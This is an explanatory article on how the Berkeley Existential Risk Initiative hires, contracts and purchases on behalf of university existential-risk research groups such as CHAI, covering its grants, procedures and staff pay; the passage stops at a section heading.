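# How the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative supported university research groups and carried Jaan Tallinn's early grants

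## Why university existential-risk groups wanted an outside charity

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) is an American charity that hires people, buys equipment and signs contracts for university researchers who study existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The researchers pay nothing for its help. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), founded it in 2017. From 2017 to 2019 BERI also passed on large donations from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the internet telephone company Skype, to other charities. The Survival and Flourishing Fund later took over distributing Tallinn's donations.

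Existential risk was a small academic field at the time, and Farquhar, Halstead and colleagues were still urging the international community to draw governments' attention to it in *Existential Risk* (2017). Three university centers recur in BERI's history. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, under the computer scientist Stuart Russell, studies how to control advanced AI systems and align their behavior with human values. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, which closed in 2024, worked in four areas: AI safety, AI strategy, biological risk and "macrostrategy", the study of what shapes humanity's long-run prospects (FHI, 2017). The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge draws on several disciplines to study dangers that could end civilization or the species, according to its *Centre for the Study of Existential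 Risk Six Month Report*.

CSER's early growth gives some idea of the administrative load on such a center. It secured its grant funding in 2015 and grew from one researcher to eight between September 2015 and August 2016. According to CSER's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Update* (2016), hiring and setting up projects took most of the year.

### How a group with money gets stuck

Suppose a donor gives a Berkeley research group enough money to pay a programmer for a few months, and the group wants the programmer to start next week. The university receives the gift because the group is part of the university and is not a separate legal entity. The gift will normally be earmarked, which means the recipient must spend it on a purpose the donor names. Anyone who spends the money must also follow university rules.

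Overhead makes research more expensive at a university. It is the part of a grant or gift that the institution keeps for general costs such as buildings, electricity and accountants. Under UC Berkeley's *Assessment and Distribution of the Campus Philanthropic Allocation and Research Administrative Fee* (2006), the campus charges a fee on each gift, including research gifts, to recover some of the cost of raising and administering the money. Research grants carry a heavier charge. UC Davis's *Understanding Indirect (Facilities and Administration) Costs and Addressing Common Myths* explains that the university negotiates a percentage with the US Department of Health and Human Services, based on its past costs, and then applies it to funded projects generally. The average rate for on-campus research was about 55 percent around 2017, according to the University of California's *UC Facilities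 and Administrative (F&A, Indirect) Cost Rates* (2025). The university adds that percentage to a project's direct costs, so $100,000 of research brings up to $55,000 of overhead, a little over a third of the total.

Hiring rules also explain some of the delay. The University of California (UC), the ten-campus public system to which Berkeley belongs, requires a competitive search for most staff jobs. UC's *PPSM-20* (2025), the current policy, requires a manager to obtain formal authorization before starting a search. The manager must then have an up-to-date position description with minimum qualifications, advertise the job with its pay scale, and assess every application against the description. Each job also has a title and a minimum and maximum salary, so a group that wants an experienced software engineer cannot simply match a technology company's pay, even if the donor would cover the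 difference.

These requirements protect applicants. An open search gives outsiders a fair chance at a public job, and written criteria make it harder to discriminate or to hire a friend. Some rules also protect existing employees. At UCOP, the UC system's central office, managers must consider qualified applicants with priority rights, such as employees who need vocational rehabilitation, before they look at anyone else. UCOP and the Berkeley campus honor each other's priority candidates. UCOP's *Hiring Process Checklist* also requires a separate approval, called position control, for every request to fill a position.

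*Open Recruitment*, from UC's agriculture and natural resources division (UC ANR), estimates how much time managers can save when hiring. A pre-classified job description saves two to four weeks of classification and another week of preparing the advertisement. Combining these shortcuts with a waiver of the search saves four to eight weeks of selection and interviews. These estimates suggest that an ordinary search in the division takes about seven to thirteen weeks. Berkeley's own figures may differ, but a research group could not hire a programmer this way to start the following week.

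UC normally expects a full search for a "limited" appointment but requires one only if the job may exceed 1,000 hours in twelve months, which is about half a year of full-time work. For longer jobs, the chief human resources officer may waive the search after consulting the officer responsible for equal opportunity, and an urgent, unforeseen need is an accepted ground. The hypothetical programmer could probably be hired on a limited appointment. The group would still have to follow the campus's local procedures, and for a job of a few weeks the paperwork may take longer than the work.

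UC also restricts hiring the programmer as an outside contractor and paying by invoice. UC San Diego's *IRS Independent Contractor Guidelines* forbid departments to use purchasing as a substitute for putting someone on the payroll. The university must first determine that the person is not an employee, because the IRS penalizes employers who get this wrong. Employees have tax withholding and legal protections that contractors lack. Across the UC system, *BFB-BUS-43 Purchases of Goods and Services; Supply Chain Management* (2026) now requires departments to submit completed tax classification forms before buying the service. It also limits the contracting out of certain work that unionized employees do.

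The University of California's purchasing policy, *BFB-BUS-43 Materiel Management* (2015), predates BERI by sixteen months. It set a threshold of $100,000 a year, above which state law required the university to award a contract to the lowest responsible bidder, meaning the lowest bidder with the resources and record to do the job. Buyers who did not advertise had to approach at least three suppliers, and nobody could split an order to avoid the competition. The rules were meant to get good value for a public institution and to let any qualified firm compete. The 2026 policy keeps the $100,000 threshold and also directs purchases between $10,000 and $250,000 toward small businesses and businesses owned by disabled veterans, wherever feasible.

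Competitive bidding was probably not the main obstacle for a group funded largely by private gifts. UC Berkeley asks departments to justify any bid exemption in writing from $100,000 upward, or from $10,000 if the funds are federal. A website, a conference or a month of copy editing costs far less than $100,000, and UC exempts personal and professional services from bidding.

The approval chain seems a likelier reason. Controlling a budget does not give a professor the power to commit the university to a contract, because UCOP's contracts and grants manual separates purchasing authority from budget authority. Purchasing authority passes from the system's president to the chancellor of each campus, and then to the campus purchasing managers, who may delegate small purchases in writing to people in departments. This protects the university from contracts that no qualified person has reviewed.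 It also means that a researcher who needs something unusual has to find the person who can sign for it, who may have no particular reason to hurry.

Universities also will not readily buy some of the things a research group needs. BERI's director gave examples in *Should there be a BERI for animal welfare or global poverty* in February 2022: monthly software subscriptions, contractors in other countries, goods from a supplier that the university does not deal with, or a research assistant needed for one month at two days' notice. When BERI invited applications in 2023, it added food and rides on an Uber account. These purchases are inexpensive, but a purchasing office built around standard suppliers and auditable expenses handles them badly. Its caution has some justification, since careless institutions waste donors' money on food and taxis.

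Berkeley's staff were also unavailable outside office hours. CHAI organized its first conference in 2017 at short notice and outside those hours, so BERI hired an event coordinator, Roxanne Heston, to do the work. Gianna Kone, an administrator who worked for Russell at the university, wrote that Heston "was able to be there when nobody else could be." BERI collected that testimonial for a funding proposal, so it was likely to be favorable. But Kone was describing a gap in her own institution's service, which makes her account more persuasive on that point than BERI's descriptions of slow universities.

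### What an outside charity changes

An independent organization can spend its own money under its own rules, so if BERI pays a programmer, the university doesn't have to run a search or approve an invoice. In its 2017 proposal, BERI attributed most of its advantage to its small size. It could decide quickly, had few restrictions on what it could fund, and could try several contractors on small projects, typically for two months, before offering anyone a longer engagement. It could also take on work that universities reward poorly, such as reproducing another group's results in usable software. This does little for a young academic, whose career depends on papers, but an engineer headed for industry may be glad to have done it.

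BERI is a public charity, one of two kinds of charitable organization that are tax-exempt under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. The other kind, the private foundation, usually gets its money from one person, family or company. A public charity draws on broader support, and in return it faces lighter regulation and its donors get more generous tax deductions. This status meant that individuals and foundations could give to BERI about as easily as to Berkeley or another American university. A donor could also earmark a gift to BERI for one research group, which could then use the money without the university ever holding it.

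People sometimes confuse what BERI did for CHAI with fiscal sponsorship, a related arrangement in which a charity receives and administers money for a project that has no charitable status of its own. Critch runs one such project, Survival and Flourishing Projects, which he describes as fiscally sponsored by the charity Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs. CHAI did not need a fiscal sponsor, because the university could already accept gifts for it, but it lacked a quick way to buy services.

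The drawback is that when BERI hires for a university group, UC's requirements to advertise the job and give former employees priority do not apply. In 2017, BERI relied instead on its executive director, who vetted every task in consultation with advisors, asking how much good it would do and whether someone else would do it anyway. This is much faster than using a search committee, but it puts a lot of trust in one person. BERI still had to follow the tax rules on contractors, which apply to small charities and universities alike.

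### The founding and the first grant

BERI dates its incorporation to February 2017. Critch had been a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit in Berkeley, and that year he moved to a full-time research post at CHAI. He ran BERI as an unpaid executive director, with a part-time operations manager, a part-time computing consultant and a few contractors, and he wanted to give it at most one day a week. Working at CHAI let him see up close the problem BERI was meant to solve. It also led to CHAI becoming BERI's first client, so BERI's early claims about how much CHAI needed it warrant some caution.

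Sources disagree about whether Critch founded or co-founded BERI. He calls himself its founder, and the EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* names nobody else. *Andrew Critch*, a profile on the site of the AI safety training program MATS, uses "co-founded" for several organizations at once, including BERI and the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills. He did co-found the Center, but the profile names no co-founder for BERI. "Founder" is very probably right, and "co-founded" looks like loose wording.

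BERI received its first grant within weeks. Its website was online by March 17, the date of the earliest archived copy listed in Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. On March 21, BERI received $14,838 from the Long-Term Future Fund, a pool of donations from the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out where a given amount of money or effort will do the most good. Critch had asked for $50,000, but $14,838 was all the fund had. The EA Giving Group, another source of money in the movement, and a personal donor-advised fund supplied the rest. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity. The donor takes the tax deduction when putting money in and later recommends which charities should receive it.

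Long-Term Future Fund's *March 2017* (2017) gives the manager's reasons for the grant to BERI. The manager thought the basic idea made sense because an entity independent of any university could help several of them and move faster than a university could. The manager also knew Critch and believed he could make it happen. The grant seemed competitive with the alternatives, and it would be possible to check in a year or two how helpful BERI had been. The manager had not looked hard at whether someone else would have funded it, reasoning that this fund was a natural first place for a new project to ask and that other likely backers would also spend their money fairly wisely.

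This argument relies heavily on personal acquaintance and contains no evidence that researchers were losing much time to administration. That standard seems reasonable for a first payment of under $15,000 to an organization about a month old. The organization had no track record to examine, and the cheapest way to find out whether the idea worked was to let Critch try it.

Open Philanthropy, a much larger grantmaker with a program on risks from advanced AI, reached a similar view and awarded BERI $403,890 in July 2017, mostly for its work with CHAI. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* (2017) reports its staff's impression that universities often struggle to spend money flexibly on technical help, administration or other support, but gives no figures. The staff valued BERI to the extent that it could provide such services to CHAI, and thought other academic institutions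 could plausibly use the same help.

Oxford was the most likely next case. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, FHI's director of research, had already told BERI he hoped his institute might benefit as BERI's capacity grew, and the two organizations were developing a few small projects. In the third quarter of 2017, Kyle Scott, who had helped run FHI's operations for several years, left Oxford to work for BERI.

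## How a group was accepted and how a request was handled

In 2017, a research group got BERI's help by asking for it. A researcher would bring a specific need, such as a conference with nobody to run it, and discuss with BERI whether it could help. BERI's funding proposal from that year describes no separate step for admitting a group, and the executive director judged each task as it came up. From 2020, BERI also invited applications. Under that process, it selected groups first, and their members could then make requests as needs arose.

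### The open calls

The earliest general invitation seems to be *BERI seeking new collaborators* (2020), which Sawyer Bernath posted in May on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site. Bernath took over running BERI that year. Until then, BERI had worked with groups at Berkeley, Oxford and Cambridge. Bernath offered free services to other university groups and to individual researchers, and mentioned that BERI could help people find new ways of working during the pandemic. BERI posted similar calls in each of the next three years.

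| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could apply | University-affiliated groups and individuals | University-affiliated groups and individuals | University-affiliated research groups and individual academics |
| Subject | Longtermist projects | Longtermist projects | Research that fits BERI's mission |
| Free services named | Equipment, food, software, an Uber account, experts hired to support research | The same | The same |
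| Deadline | June 20 | June 26 | August 31 |
| BERI's total support to date | Over $2 million | Over $4 million | Over $6 million |

Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is among the most important things people can do now. The word is common among effective altruists but rare elsewhere, so a computer scientist worried about AI might not have recognized her work in BERI's 2021 or 2022 calls. The 2023 wording was easier for outsiders to understand. That year BERI also explained that it was offering help that researchers would find difficult or impossible to get through normal university channels.

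None of these calls mentions charging a fee, taking a share of the group's grants or requiring an acknowledgment in its papers. Applicants had to meet a deadline, and Bernath's *BERI is seeking new collaborators (2022)* gave them just under six weeks. Because BERI charged nothing, every group it accepted added to its costs, and the number it could accept depended partly on donors. Open Philanthropy recommended a $70,000 grant so that BERI could accept more applicants in 2024.

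### Judging fit, and the trial

BERI's stated mission is to improve civilization's long-term prospects for survival and flourishing, which could cover much academic research. But in 2017 it supported only people working on AI safety, because that was the area its leaders knew. It left open the possibility of adding other risks later. AI research still accounted for most of its collaborations in February 2022, according to Bernath in *Should there be a BERI for animal welfare or global poverty*. Focusing on a familiar field is sensible for a small charity that has to judge research quickly, but it meant that a group studying engineered pandemics in 2017 would have had trouble getting support, however good its work was.

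The calls don't list scoring criteria or the number of places, so applicants could not tell how strong the competition was. Applicants did not need to belong to a large center or work at a famous university. Bernath wrote in the same 2022 discussion that BERI was helping some individual professors and that this had done some good. Teesside University's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative collaboration fund* lists a project on existential risks from AI that ran there from January to December 2021. The project began before the 2021 call, so its researchers may have answered the 2020 call.

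In 2023 BERI advertised for "trial collaborators". The call gives neither the length of a trial nor the requirements for passing it. BERI already tried out its contractors on small projects, and the same reasoning applies to research groups. Over a few months of small purchases, BERI could see whether a group used the help and made sensible requests before committing to more. BERI also had reason to be careful about permanent promises in 2023, when it took on twice as many new collaborators as in any earlier year.

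People qualified for BERI's help as members of an accepted group, so they could stop qualifying when they left. One respondent to BERI's January 2022 survey of collaborators had left a supported organization, no longer qualified for help, and had to move operations elsewhere.

### Why BERI did not ask for effective altruists

Much of BERI's early money and many of its contacts came from effective altruism, but applicants did not have to belong to the movement. BERI's executive director explained this policy on the EA Forum, in reply to a question about whether the organization was "EA-aligned".

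The director acknowledged many connections between BERI and the effective altruism movement. BERI had shared an office for a year with the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organizations, and had advertised jobs on the movement's job board and at a 2019 job fair. Several employees, including the director, considered themselves aligned with the movement. The director was happy for others to call BERI an effective altruist organization but preferred "EA friendly", and had seen no need to label BERI on its website.

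BERI did not brand itself as part of the movement, mainly because it wanted to work with anyone trying to reduce existential risk and the director worried that the label would make researchers outside the movement less likely to get in touch. The director also thought that asking organizations to declare their alignment could encourage people to divide the world into insiders and outsiders.

This seems right for a charity that buys things for professors, since a researcher's views on where to donate have little to do with whether her laboratory needs a programmer. But BERI was posting its calls on the effective altruism movement's forum, where a researcher with no interest in the movement was unlikely to see them. The calls did ask readers to pass the news on, which would have helped somewhat.

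### From a request to a payment

Under the 2017 rule, BERI's executive director vetted every task for "impact and replaceability", where replaceability meant whether someone else would do the work anyway. For example, if a group asked for a copy editor and its department already employed one with time to spare, BERI would add almost nothing by paying for the work, even if the editing was valuable. Paying would add more if a senior researcher would otherwise have to spend a week on the editing, because the researcher could spend that week on research instead.

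Both judgments are difficult. Nobody can measure how much a better-edited paper reduces the risk of human extinction, so the director had to rely on an opinion of the research and the researchers. Replaceability is easier to judge because it is a factual question, and someone who knows the department can often answer it by asking.

The rule did not include a separate legal test. The operations manager handled legal compliance, along with payroll and bringing in new staff. BERI had to follow the tax rules on contractors and a rule that a charity of its kind may not spend money for someone's private benefit. An Uber account for a research group, for example, is fine if its members use it for work. By 2026 BERI faced more legal questions, and its advertisement for a deputy director listed payments across borders, intellectual property, California's rules on contractors, and self-dealing, in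 which insiders use a charity's money for their own ends.

Once BERI had approved a contractor, researchers could often send requests directly to the contractor without going through the director. For example, BERI lent CHAI a professional web developer while the center tried to hire its own through the university. Smitha Milli, who was about to start a doctorate at Berkeley, had built CHAI's website and used to maintain it. She or a colleague would email the developer a change, and he usually made it the same day. The rule that Critch vetted every task must have applied to the arrangement as a whole, since it would have made little sense for him to assess the impact of each correction to a web page.

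BERI later extended this approach to whole groups. It checked that a group's aims were relevant to its mission, then tried to pay for whatever would help the group pursue them. A professor whose research BERI already valued did not have to justify a software subscription. This saved effort on both sides, because assessing a $30 purchase can easily take more than $30 worth of someone's time. It also made the choice of group much more important, since a mistake there would affect everything BERI bought for the group afterward.

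In October 2024, Elizabeth Cooper, then BERI's deputy director, described the daily work. She spent 35 percent of her time directly supporting university collaborations through check-in calls, recruiting, purchasing, and processing payments and reimbursements. About half of BERI's work, including new requests from collaborators, was unplanned or had no fixed deadline. Over two weeks she had logged 80 tasks, which took between one minute and two and a half hours each. She spoke to the executive director almost every day, so she could quickly get a second opinion on a doubtful request. She did not mention a formal review of each request's impact.

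### What BERI recorded

In 2017 BERI promised to keep four kinds of record and to show them to funders in confidence:

- the requests it received;
- its reasons for agreeing to each request or turning it down;
- how satisfied researchers were, with measures such as the hours BERI had saved them or the interruptions it had prevented;
- the hours its contractors worked.

BERI said it would not put these records on its website. Confidentiality lets a director write more honestly about why a professor's idea seemed weak, and researchers may not want rivals to know what they are buying. But it also meant that outsiders could not learn from the records how often BERI said no, or to whom. The open calls don't show this either, because they list typical purchases but no exclusions. By 2022 BERI was publishing annual reports and survey results.

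The records also made poor service easier to detect than poor choices of which groups to support. BERI planned to treat its collaborators' satisfaction as a sign of success "to the extent that we trust our choice of collaborators". That qualification matters because a group doing useless research would be just as pleased with a free web developer as one doing excellent research, and would probably report saving just as many hours.

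### One request: CHAI's 2017 workshop

The process could be quite informal. For example, BERI hired Roxanne Heston to coordinate CHAI's first workshop when BERI was at most a few months old.

BERI did not publish Critch's reasoning, but the request would have passed the replaceability test easily. The university's staff could not do the job, and the most likely substitutes were CHAI's own researchers, who had a workshop to prepare for. The impact was harder to judge because, when it hired Heston, BERI could not have known whether a meeting of AI safety researchers would lead to new projects. The cost was small enough that this uncertainty probably did not matter much.

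Gianna Kone, the Berkeley administrator who praised Heston's work, also thought that a regular partner who knew the university's contacts and policies could keep filling such gaps. BERI took up the idea in its proposal to Open Philanthropy and asked for money to hire a contract event coordinator. The coordinator would find venues, handle registration and look after arrangements on the day, so CHAI would not have to start from nothing for its next event. BERI ranked the job roughly third among the six it wanted to fill for CHAI, behind a machine learning engineer and a generalist for odd jobs.

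### Where the procedure could fail

For most of its history, beginning with Critch's part-time directorship, BERI had very few people to answer requests. When Bernath advertised for a deputy in *BERI is hiring a Deputy Director* (2022), BERI was supporting 22 groups and had not added to its core staff in three years. Its other recent hires worked inside particular research groups and did not run the organization. In the January 2022 survey, five of the ten favorable comments praised the respondent's own contact at BERI, who in most cases was presumably Bernath. Researchers liked dealing with one person who answered quickly, but they would have had a problem if he had fallen ill or quit. BERI was still short of staff in April 2026, when it was advertising a deputy's post that combined what would be five or six jobs at a larger organization.

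The 2017 rule also gave Critch a great deal of discretion. BERI said it consulted advisors, but it gave them no veto. Because Critch also worked at CHAI, he could approve help for his own colleagues. There is no sign that he favored them improperly, but a university would normally want someone else to approve such a decision. The deputy director's job advertised in 2026 includes quarterly reports to BERI's board, which let the board question the staff's choices, though usually after the money has been paid out.

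Finally, personal connections helped. CHAI and FHI found BERI early because their staff already moved in the same circles as its founder. BERI tried to meet others too, and Timelines Wiki lists two meet-and-greet events in November 2017, one in Berkeley and one online. The open calls reached more people, but mostly readers of one forum. A director with such connections knows the field well enough to tell whether another organization is about to fund the same thing, but is less likely to hear from a good researcher at an unfamiliar university who has never heard of BERI.

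## Hiring, purchasing and contracting in the university's place

Once BERI had agreed to help a research group, it could employ someone, hire a contractor or buy what the group needed. BERI signed the contract in each case, and the group received the work or goods. The table shows each party's usual legal position under American law. A written agreement can change some of these terms, especially ownership.

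| | Employee | Contractor | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs | BERI and the employee | BERI and the contractor | BERI and the seller |
| Who pays | BERI, often with money a donor earmarked for the group | The same | The same |
| Who directs the work | The research group, day to day | The group asks for a result and the contractor decides how to produce it | The group chooses and uses the goods |
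| Who bears the main legal risk | BERI, as employer | BERI, if the contractor should have been an employee; otherwise largely the contractor | BERI, as buyer |
| Who owns the result | BERI holds the copyright in what the employee writes on the job | The contractor holds the copyright until signing it over | BERI owns the equipment |

The university still has some responsibility. If a professor sets an employee's hours and assigns her tasks, a court may decide that the university is her employer too.

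### The jobs BERI planned for CHAI

In its 2017 proposal, BERI asked for money to fill six contract posts for CHAI. The first was a machine learning engineer, who would prepare CHAI's software for public release, turn theoretical algorithms into working programs and measure which performed better. BERI also wanted engineers to help CHAI develop AI virtual assistant software.

The lower-ranked jobs were more modest. A typesetter would format papers in LaTeX, which most mathematicians and computer scientists use to write them. A Python developer would review code and resolve conflicts between software packages, and an illustrator would draw graphics for papers and talks. The generalist's sample tasks included researching design firms and finding ergonomic desk arrangements.

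BERI budgeted $241,400 for these contractors over eighteen months. That is about $2,200 a month for each post, so most of the jobs can only have been occasional work. BERI could move money between roles if, for example, CHAI turned out to need more programming and fewer drawings.

The two-month trials applied to employees as well as contractors. BERI expected to try a few people for some roles before finding someone capable, reliable and communicative, and it budgeted for several trials per role. This is a sensible way to hire when ability is hard to judge from an application. A department that has spent two or three months on a search has a strong reason to keep the person it chose, whereas BERI could let a trial end and start another.

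### The engineers

In January 2019, Open Philanthropy recommended $250,000 for BERI to hire machine learning research engineers, "temporarily or permanently", to work only on the collaboration with CHAI. At the salaries BERI paid its engineers in 2023, the grant would cover one engineer for roughly 18 to 21 months, before benefits and payroll taxes. Open Philanthropy had talked to professors and students and concluded that CHAI could make more progress with more engineering support. Researchers who want an engineer have an interest in saying they need one, but they also know best which experiments are held up because nobody has written the code.

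A larger grant followed in November 2019, when Open Philanthropy recommended $705,000 over two years. It included one year of pay for machine learning researchers hired by BERI and two years of support for CHAI. Open Philanthropy did not publish the split, so the two grants' $955,000 total should not be read as spending on engineers alone. Open Philanthropy was evidently willing to continue its support, but only ten months had passed since the first grant, which left little time for the engineers' work to appear in published research.

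Open Philanthropy described the purpose of the two grants without naming any engineers or software. The 2017 list of tasks gives a better idea of the work CHAI wanted, but it was only a plan. The engineers' contribution would be hard to trace even with a full list of CHAI's papers, because someone who cleans up a code package or reruns another group's experiment may get only a line in the acknowledgments. The evidence that the engineers were useful is therefore mainly the judgment of CHAI's researchers and Open Philanthropy. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also gave $247,000 for the collaboration in 2020, as CHAI (2020) announced that December.

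The first grant was for "research engineers" and the second was for "researchers". This may be loose wording, but the difference matters for understanding what kind of organization BERI was. An engineer who maintains a laboratory's software is support staff, whereas a researcher does the laboratory's main work, and a university would normally want to choose its own researchers.

BERI used the same arrangement outside Berkeley. On November 10, 2021, it advertised for a full-time machine learning software engineer to work with the Autonomous Learning Laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. The engineer would build a software library for "Seldonian" algorithms, which let a user set limits on a machine learning system's behavior and require the algorithm to respect them with high probability.

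A lender, for example, might want a model whose approval rates for men and women differ by no more than five percentage points. The user writes the limit as a function *g* that is positive whenever a model breaks it. Here *g* is the difference in approval rates minus 0.05. The user also chooses a tolerance *δ*, the largest acceptable chance of getting a model that breaks the limit. If *D* is the training data and *a(D)* is the model that the algorithm returns, the algorithm must satisfy

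Pr(*g*(*a(D)*) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − *δ*.

With *δ* at 0.05, the probability that the algorithm returns a model that breaks the limit is at most 5 percent. The algorithm usually chooses a candidate model using some of the data and tests it on the rest. If the candidate fails, the algorithm reports that it found no solution. Turning this procedure into a library that a bank could use takes a lot of programming, so it suited a hired engineer.

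A Long-Term Future Fund grant for the project gave BERI at least a year's funding for the job, which BERI thought was long enough to build the library's core. It would have to raise more money to extend the job. An interested reader of the advertisement asked where people in AI safety had discussed how useful the work would be. The poster replied that they knew of no such discussion, but that the fund's decision to pay for the work might count as evidence. That is fairly weak evidence for someone deciding whether to change jobs, though the advertisement also linked to the laboratory's academic paper.

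### What BERI paid

Intellispect and Siviq, two websites that republish charities' tax filings, list the pay of BERI's highest earners. The figures below exclude benefits and other compensation.

| | Job | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthony Barrett | Senior policy analyst | $179,593 | $191,652 | $212,733 |
| Austin Hoag | Machine learning engineer | $138,135 | $170,962 | Not listed |
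| Ian Baker | Machine learning engineer | Not listed | $141,307 | $155,625 |
| Sawyer Bernath | Executive director | $116,251 | $134,116 | $150,352 |

Both engineers earned more than Bernath, who ran the organization. BERI could pay them more because it had no university salary scale to follow, and it had to compete with technology companies for people who could write machine learning software. Hoag's pay rose by almost a quarter in 2023, although he may have worked only part of 2022.

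BERI did not say in its filings which groups the engineers served. Hoag may have taken the Massachusetts job, since BERI advertised it late in 2021 and he was on the payroll the next year. The table covers years after the 2019 grants for CHAI's engineers, so it does not show what those first engineers earned. Charities also have to name ordinary employees on the form only if they earn more than $100,000, so a junior or part-time engineer would not appear.

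Some people who worked in a group with BERI's money received stipends instead of salaries. Open Philanthropy recommended $500,000 over two years for interns at CHAI, to cover their research stipends, software and computing. Whoever pays a stipend still has to check whether the recipient is legally an employee, because calling the payment a stipend does not settle that.

### Barrett and the AI standards work

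BERI's best-paid employee, Anthony Barrett, worked on policy with the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (CLTC), a research center at UC Berkeley. He specializes in AI risk-management standards, which set out how developers should find, measure and reduce the dangers of an AI system.

BERI employed Barrett, while CLTC gave him an academic home and a visiting title. BERI's 2023 tax filing lists him as a full-time employee, working forty hours a week. *Nonnecke co-authors policy brief on AI risk management standards*, from CITRIS, a University of California technology institute, describes Barrett and his colleague Jessica Newman together as CLTC researchers. Barrett (2023), in *Future Proof?*, a talk that October, listed himself as both a visiting scholar at CLTC and a senior policy analyst at BERI. His contact address was a Berkeley one.

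Open Philanthropy also funded BERI and CLTC separately. It reports that in February 2024 it recommended $713,000 for BERI to develop risk-management frameworks and analyze AI standards, and a grant to CLTC for related work. It had already supported BERI's work in April 2022. In October 2022, Barrett advertised for a research assistant in standards development; the EA Forum's entry on BERI links to the advertisement.

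Much of the work built on the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary and very general framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Barrett and his colleagues were preparing a "profile", a more detailed guide to applying the framework to general-purpose AI systems. They wanted it to cover present and future risks and identify the most important steps for developers. Barrett also wrote a policy brief with Newman and Brandie Nonnecke, who directed CITRIS's policy laboratory. Their first recommendation was that US and EU policymakers require developers of advanced AI to follow suitable risk-management standards.

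Barrett called the guide a UC Berkeley profile, so the university got the credit for work that a BERI employee helped to write. This is normal for a visiting scholar, and copyright matters little for guidance meant for everyone to use. It matters more that a legislator reading CITRIS's announcement could not have learned from its description of Barrett that his salary came from a private charity, which a donor concerned about AI risk had funded for this work. Barrett disclosed his BERI post in his talk and on the EA Forum. The same problem can arise when a donor pays for a policy researcher on the university's own payroll, though BERI's role adds another organization to disclose.

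### Contractors

CHAI's web developer is the clearest example of how a contractor could save researchers time. Smitha Milli, the student who had maintained the website before him, wrote in BERI's proposal that he handled requests much faster than she had and needed almost no supervision, which left her more time to learn about AI and AI safety. The university pays a doctoral student the same stipend whether she fixes web pages or does research, so the effect on her research is easy to overlook. She loses both the time spent on the website and her train of thought when she stops to fix a page.

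BERI's help saved Milli time, but probably not much. She did not estimate the hours she had saved, and maintaining one center's website is a minor job. BERI's developer was also only filling in until CHAI could hire its own. But BERI was designed to fill small, temporary gaps like this one, and it could do so without hiring a new employee or making a long-term promise.

BERI occasionally paid for tools that could be used beyond a single research group. In December 2017 it commissioned Michael Keenan to work on a program that converts Google Docs into Markdown, a simple text format that some blogs require. According to Timelines Wiki, he adapted an existing add-on.

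Using contractors poses a legal difficulty for BERI in particular. Since January 2020, California law has presumed that a worker is an employee unless the hirer can show that the worker is free from the hirer's control, does work outside the hirer's usual business (as a plumber does for a bakery), and has an independent trade in that kind of work. BERI's usual business is supplying research groups with help, so it could struggle to show that an engineer it lends to a laboratory works outside that business. The law has exemptions for some professional services and for dealings between businesses, and many freelancers qualify for one.

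In 2017, BERI planned to engage its first machine learning engineer as a contractor, but by 2022 it had its engineers on the payroll. This may be partly because an engineer who works full time for a year on tasks a professor assigns looks much more like an employee than a web developer who answers occasional emails.

BERI still relied heavily on contractors. In 2022 it spent $1,018,204 on outside services other than legal, accounting and similar professional fees, slightly more than the $948,456 it spent on employees' pay and benefits. In 2023 the figures were about $910,000 and $2.1 million, but that year's totals include a large training program that BERI hosted. BERI reported filing 53 of the tax forms that American payers use mainly for contractors. Most of its contractors probably earned modest sums. The only one Siviq lists above the $100,000 reporting threshold for 2024 is Clearview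 Studios, a San Francisco company that received $108,834.

Many of the people who provided services for BERI's collaborations were abroad. In 2023 BERI reported 25 in Europe and five in East Asia and the Pacific, counting employees, agents and contractors. Its services there cost about $267,000, so these people earned less than $9,000 each from BERI on average. The jobs were mostly small, and setting up payments to a new country for each one would have been a lot of work for a university office.

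A guidebook from Cyclotron Road, a program for scientist-entrepreneurs at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, describes how another research institution handles consultants. The laboratory is separate from the Berkeley campus and has its own rules. It limits an individual consultant to 90 paid days a year and adds about 24 percent to the bill for procurement overhead, so a $10,000 consulting job costs about $12,400. A consultant who will do hands-on work there must also go through a safety analysis before starting, which helps protect people from injury.

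### Equipment, software, food and rides

When BERI buys something for a research group, it deals with the seller and pays the bill. Ownership hardly matters for food or a month's software subscription, but equipment lasts longer, and BERI keeps it on its own books. At the end of 2023, BERI held equipment that had cost $716,504 and was worth $558,739 after depreciation. It charged all of that year's depreciation to its programs, which suggests that nearly all the equipment was for research groups and hosted programs rather than BERI's own office.

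CHAI's computing cluster was probably the largest single purchase. Machine learning experiments need many processors running for days at a time, which a group can rent from a cloud company or buy. Open Philanthropy recommended $1,126,160, probably in February 2022, for BERI to help set up a cluster for CHAI, buy computing resources and hire a part-time administrator to help manage it. Giving the money to BERI instead of the university let one organization buy the machines and hire the administrator under one budget, without university overhead on the gift.

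A drawback of using machines that BERI owns is that the group needs to know who insures them, who repairs them and what happens to them if the collaboration ends. BERI could lend them, give them to the university or move them to another group, but as a charity it must keep them in charitable use. A university may take months to buy equipment, but it has already settled these questions for the equipment it owns.

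In 2022, Bernath offered to maintain an Uber account for collaborators' trips. BERI pays for the rides, so researchers don't have to pay first, keep the receipt and wait to be reimbursed. Claiming back a $25 ride takes about as much work as claiming back a flight.

The University of California now has its own Uber business program, so BERI's advantage has shrunk. Travelers add a corporate credit card to their personal Uber accounts, which works well for professors and administrators who have such a card but less well for visiting students, who probably don't. The risk of a shared account is that many people can charge rides to it, so BERI has to check that they were traveling for work.

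### Whether BERI sidesteps the rules

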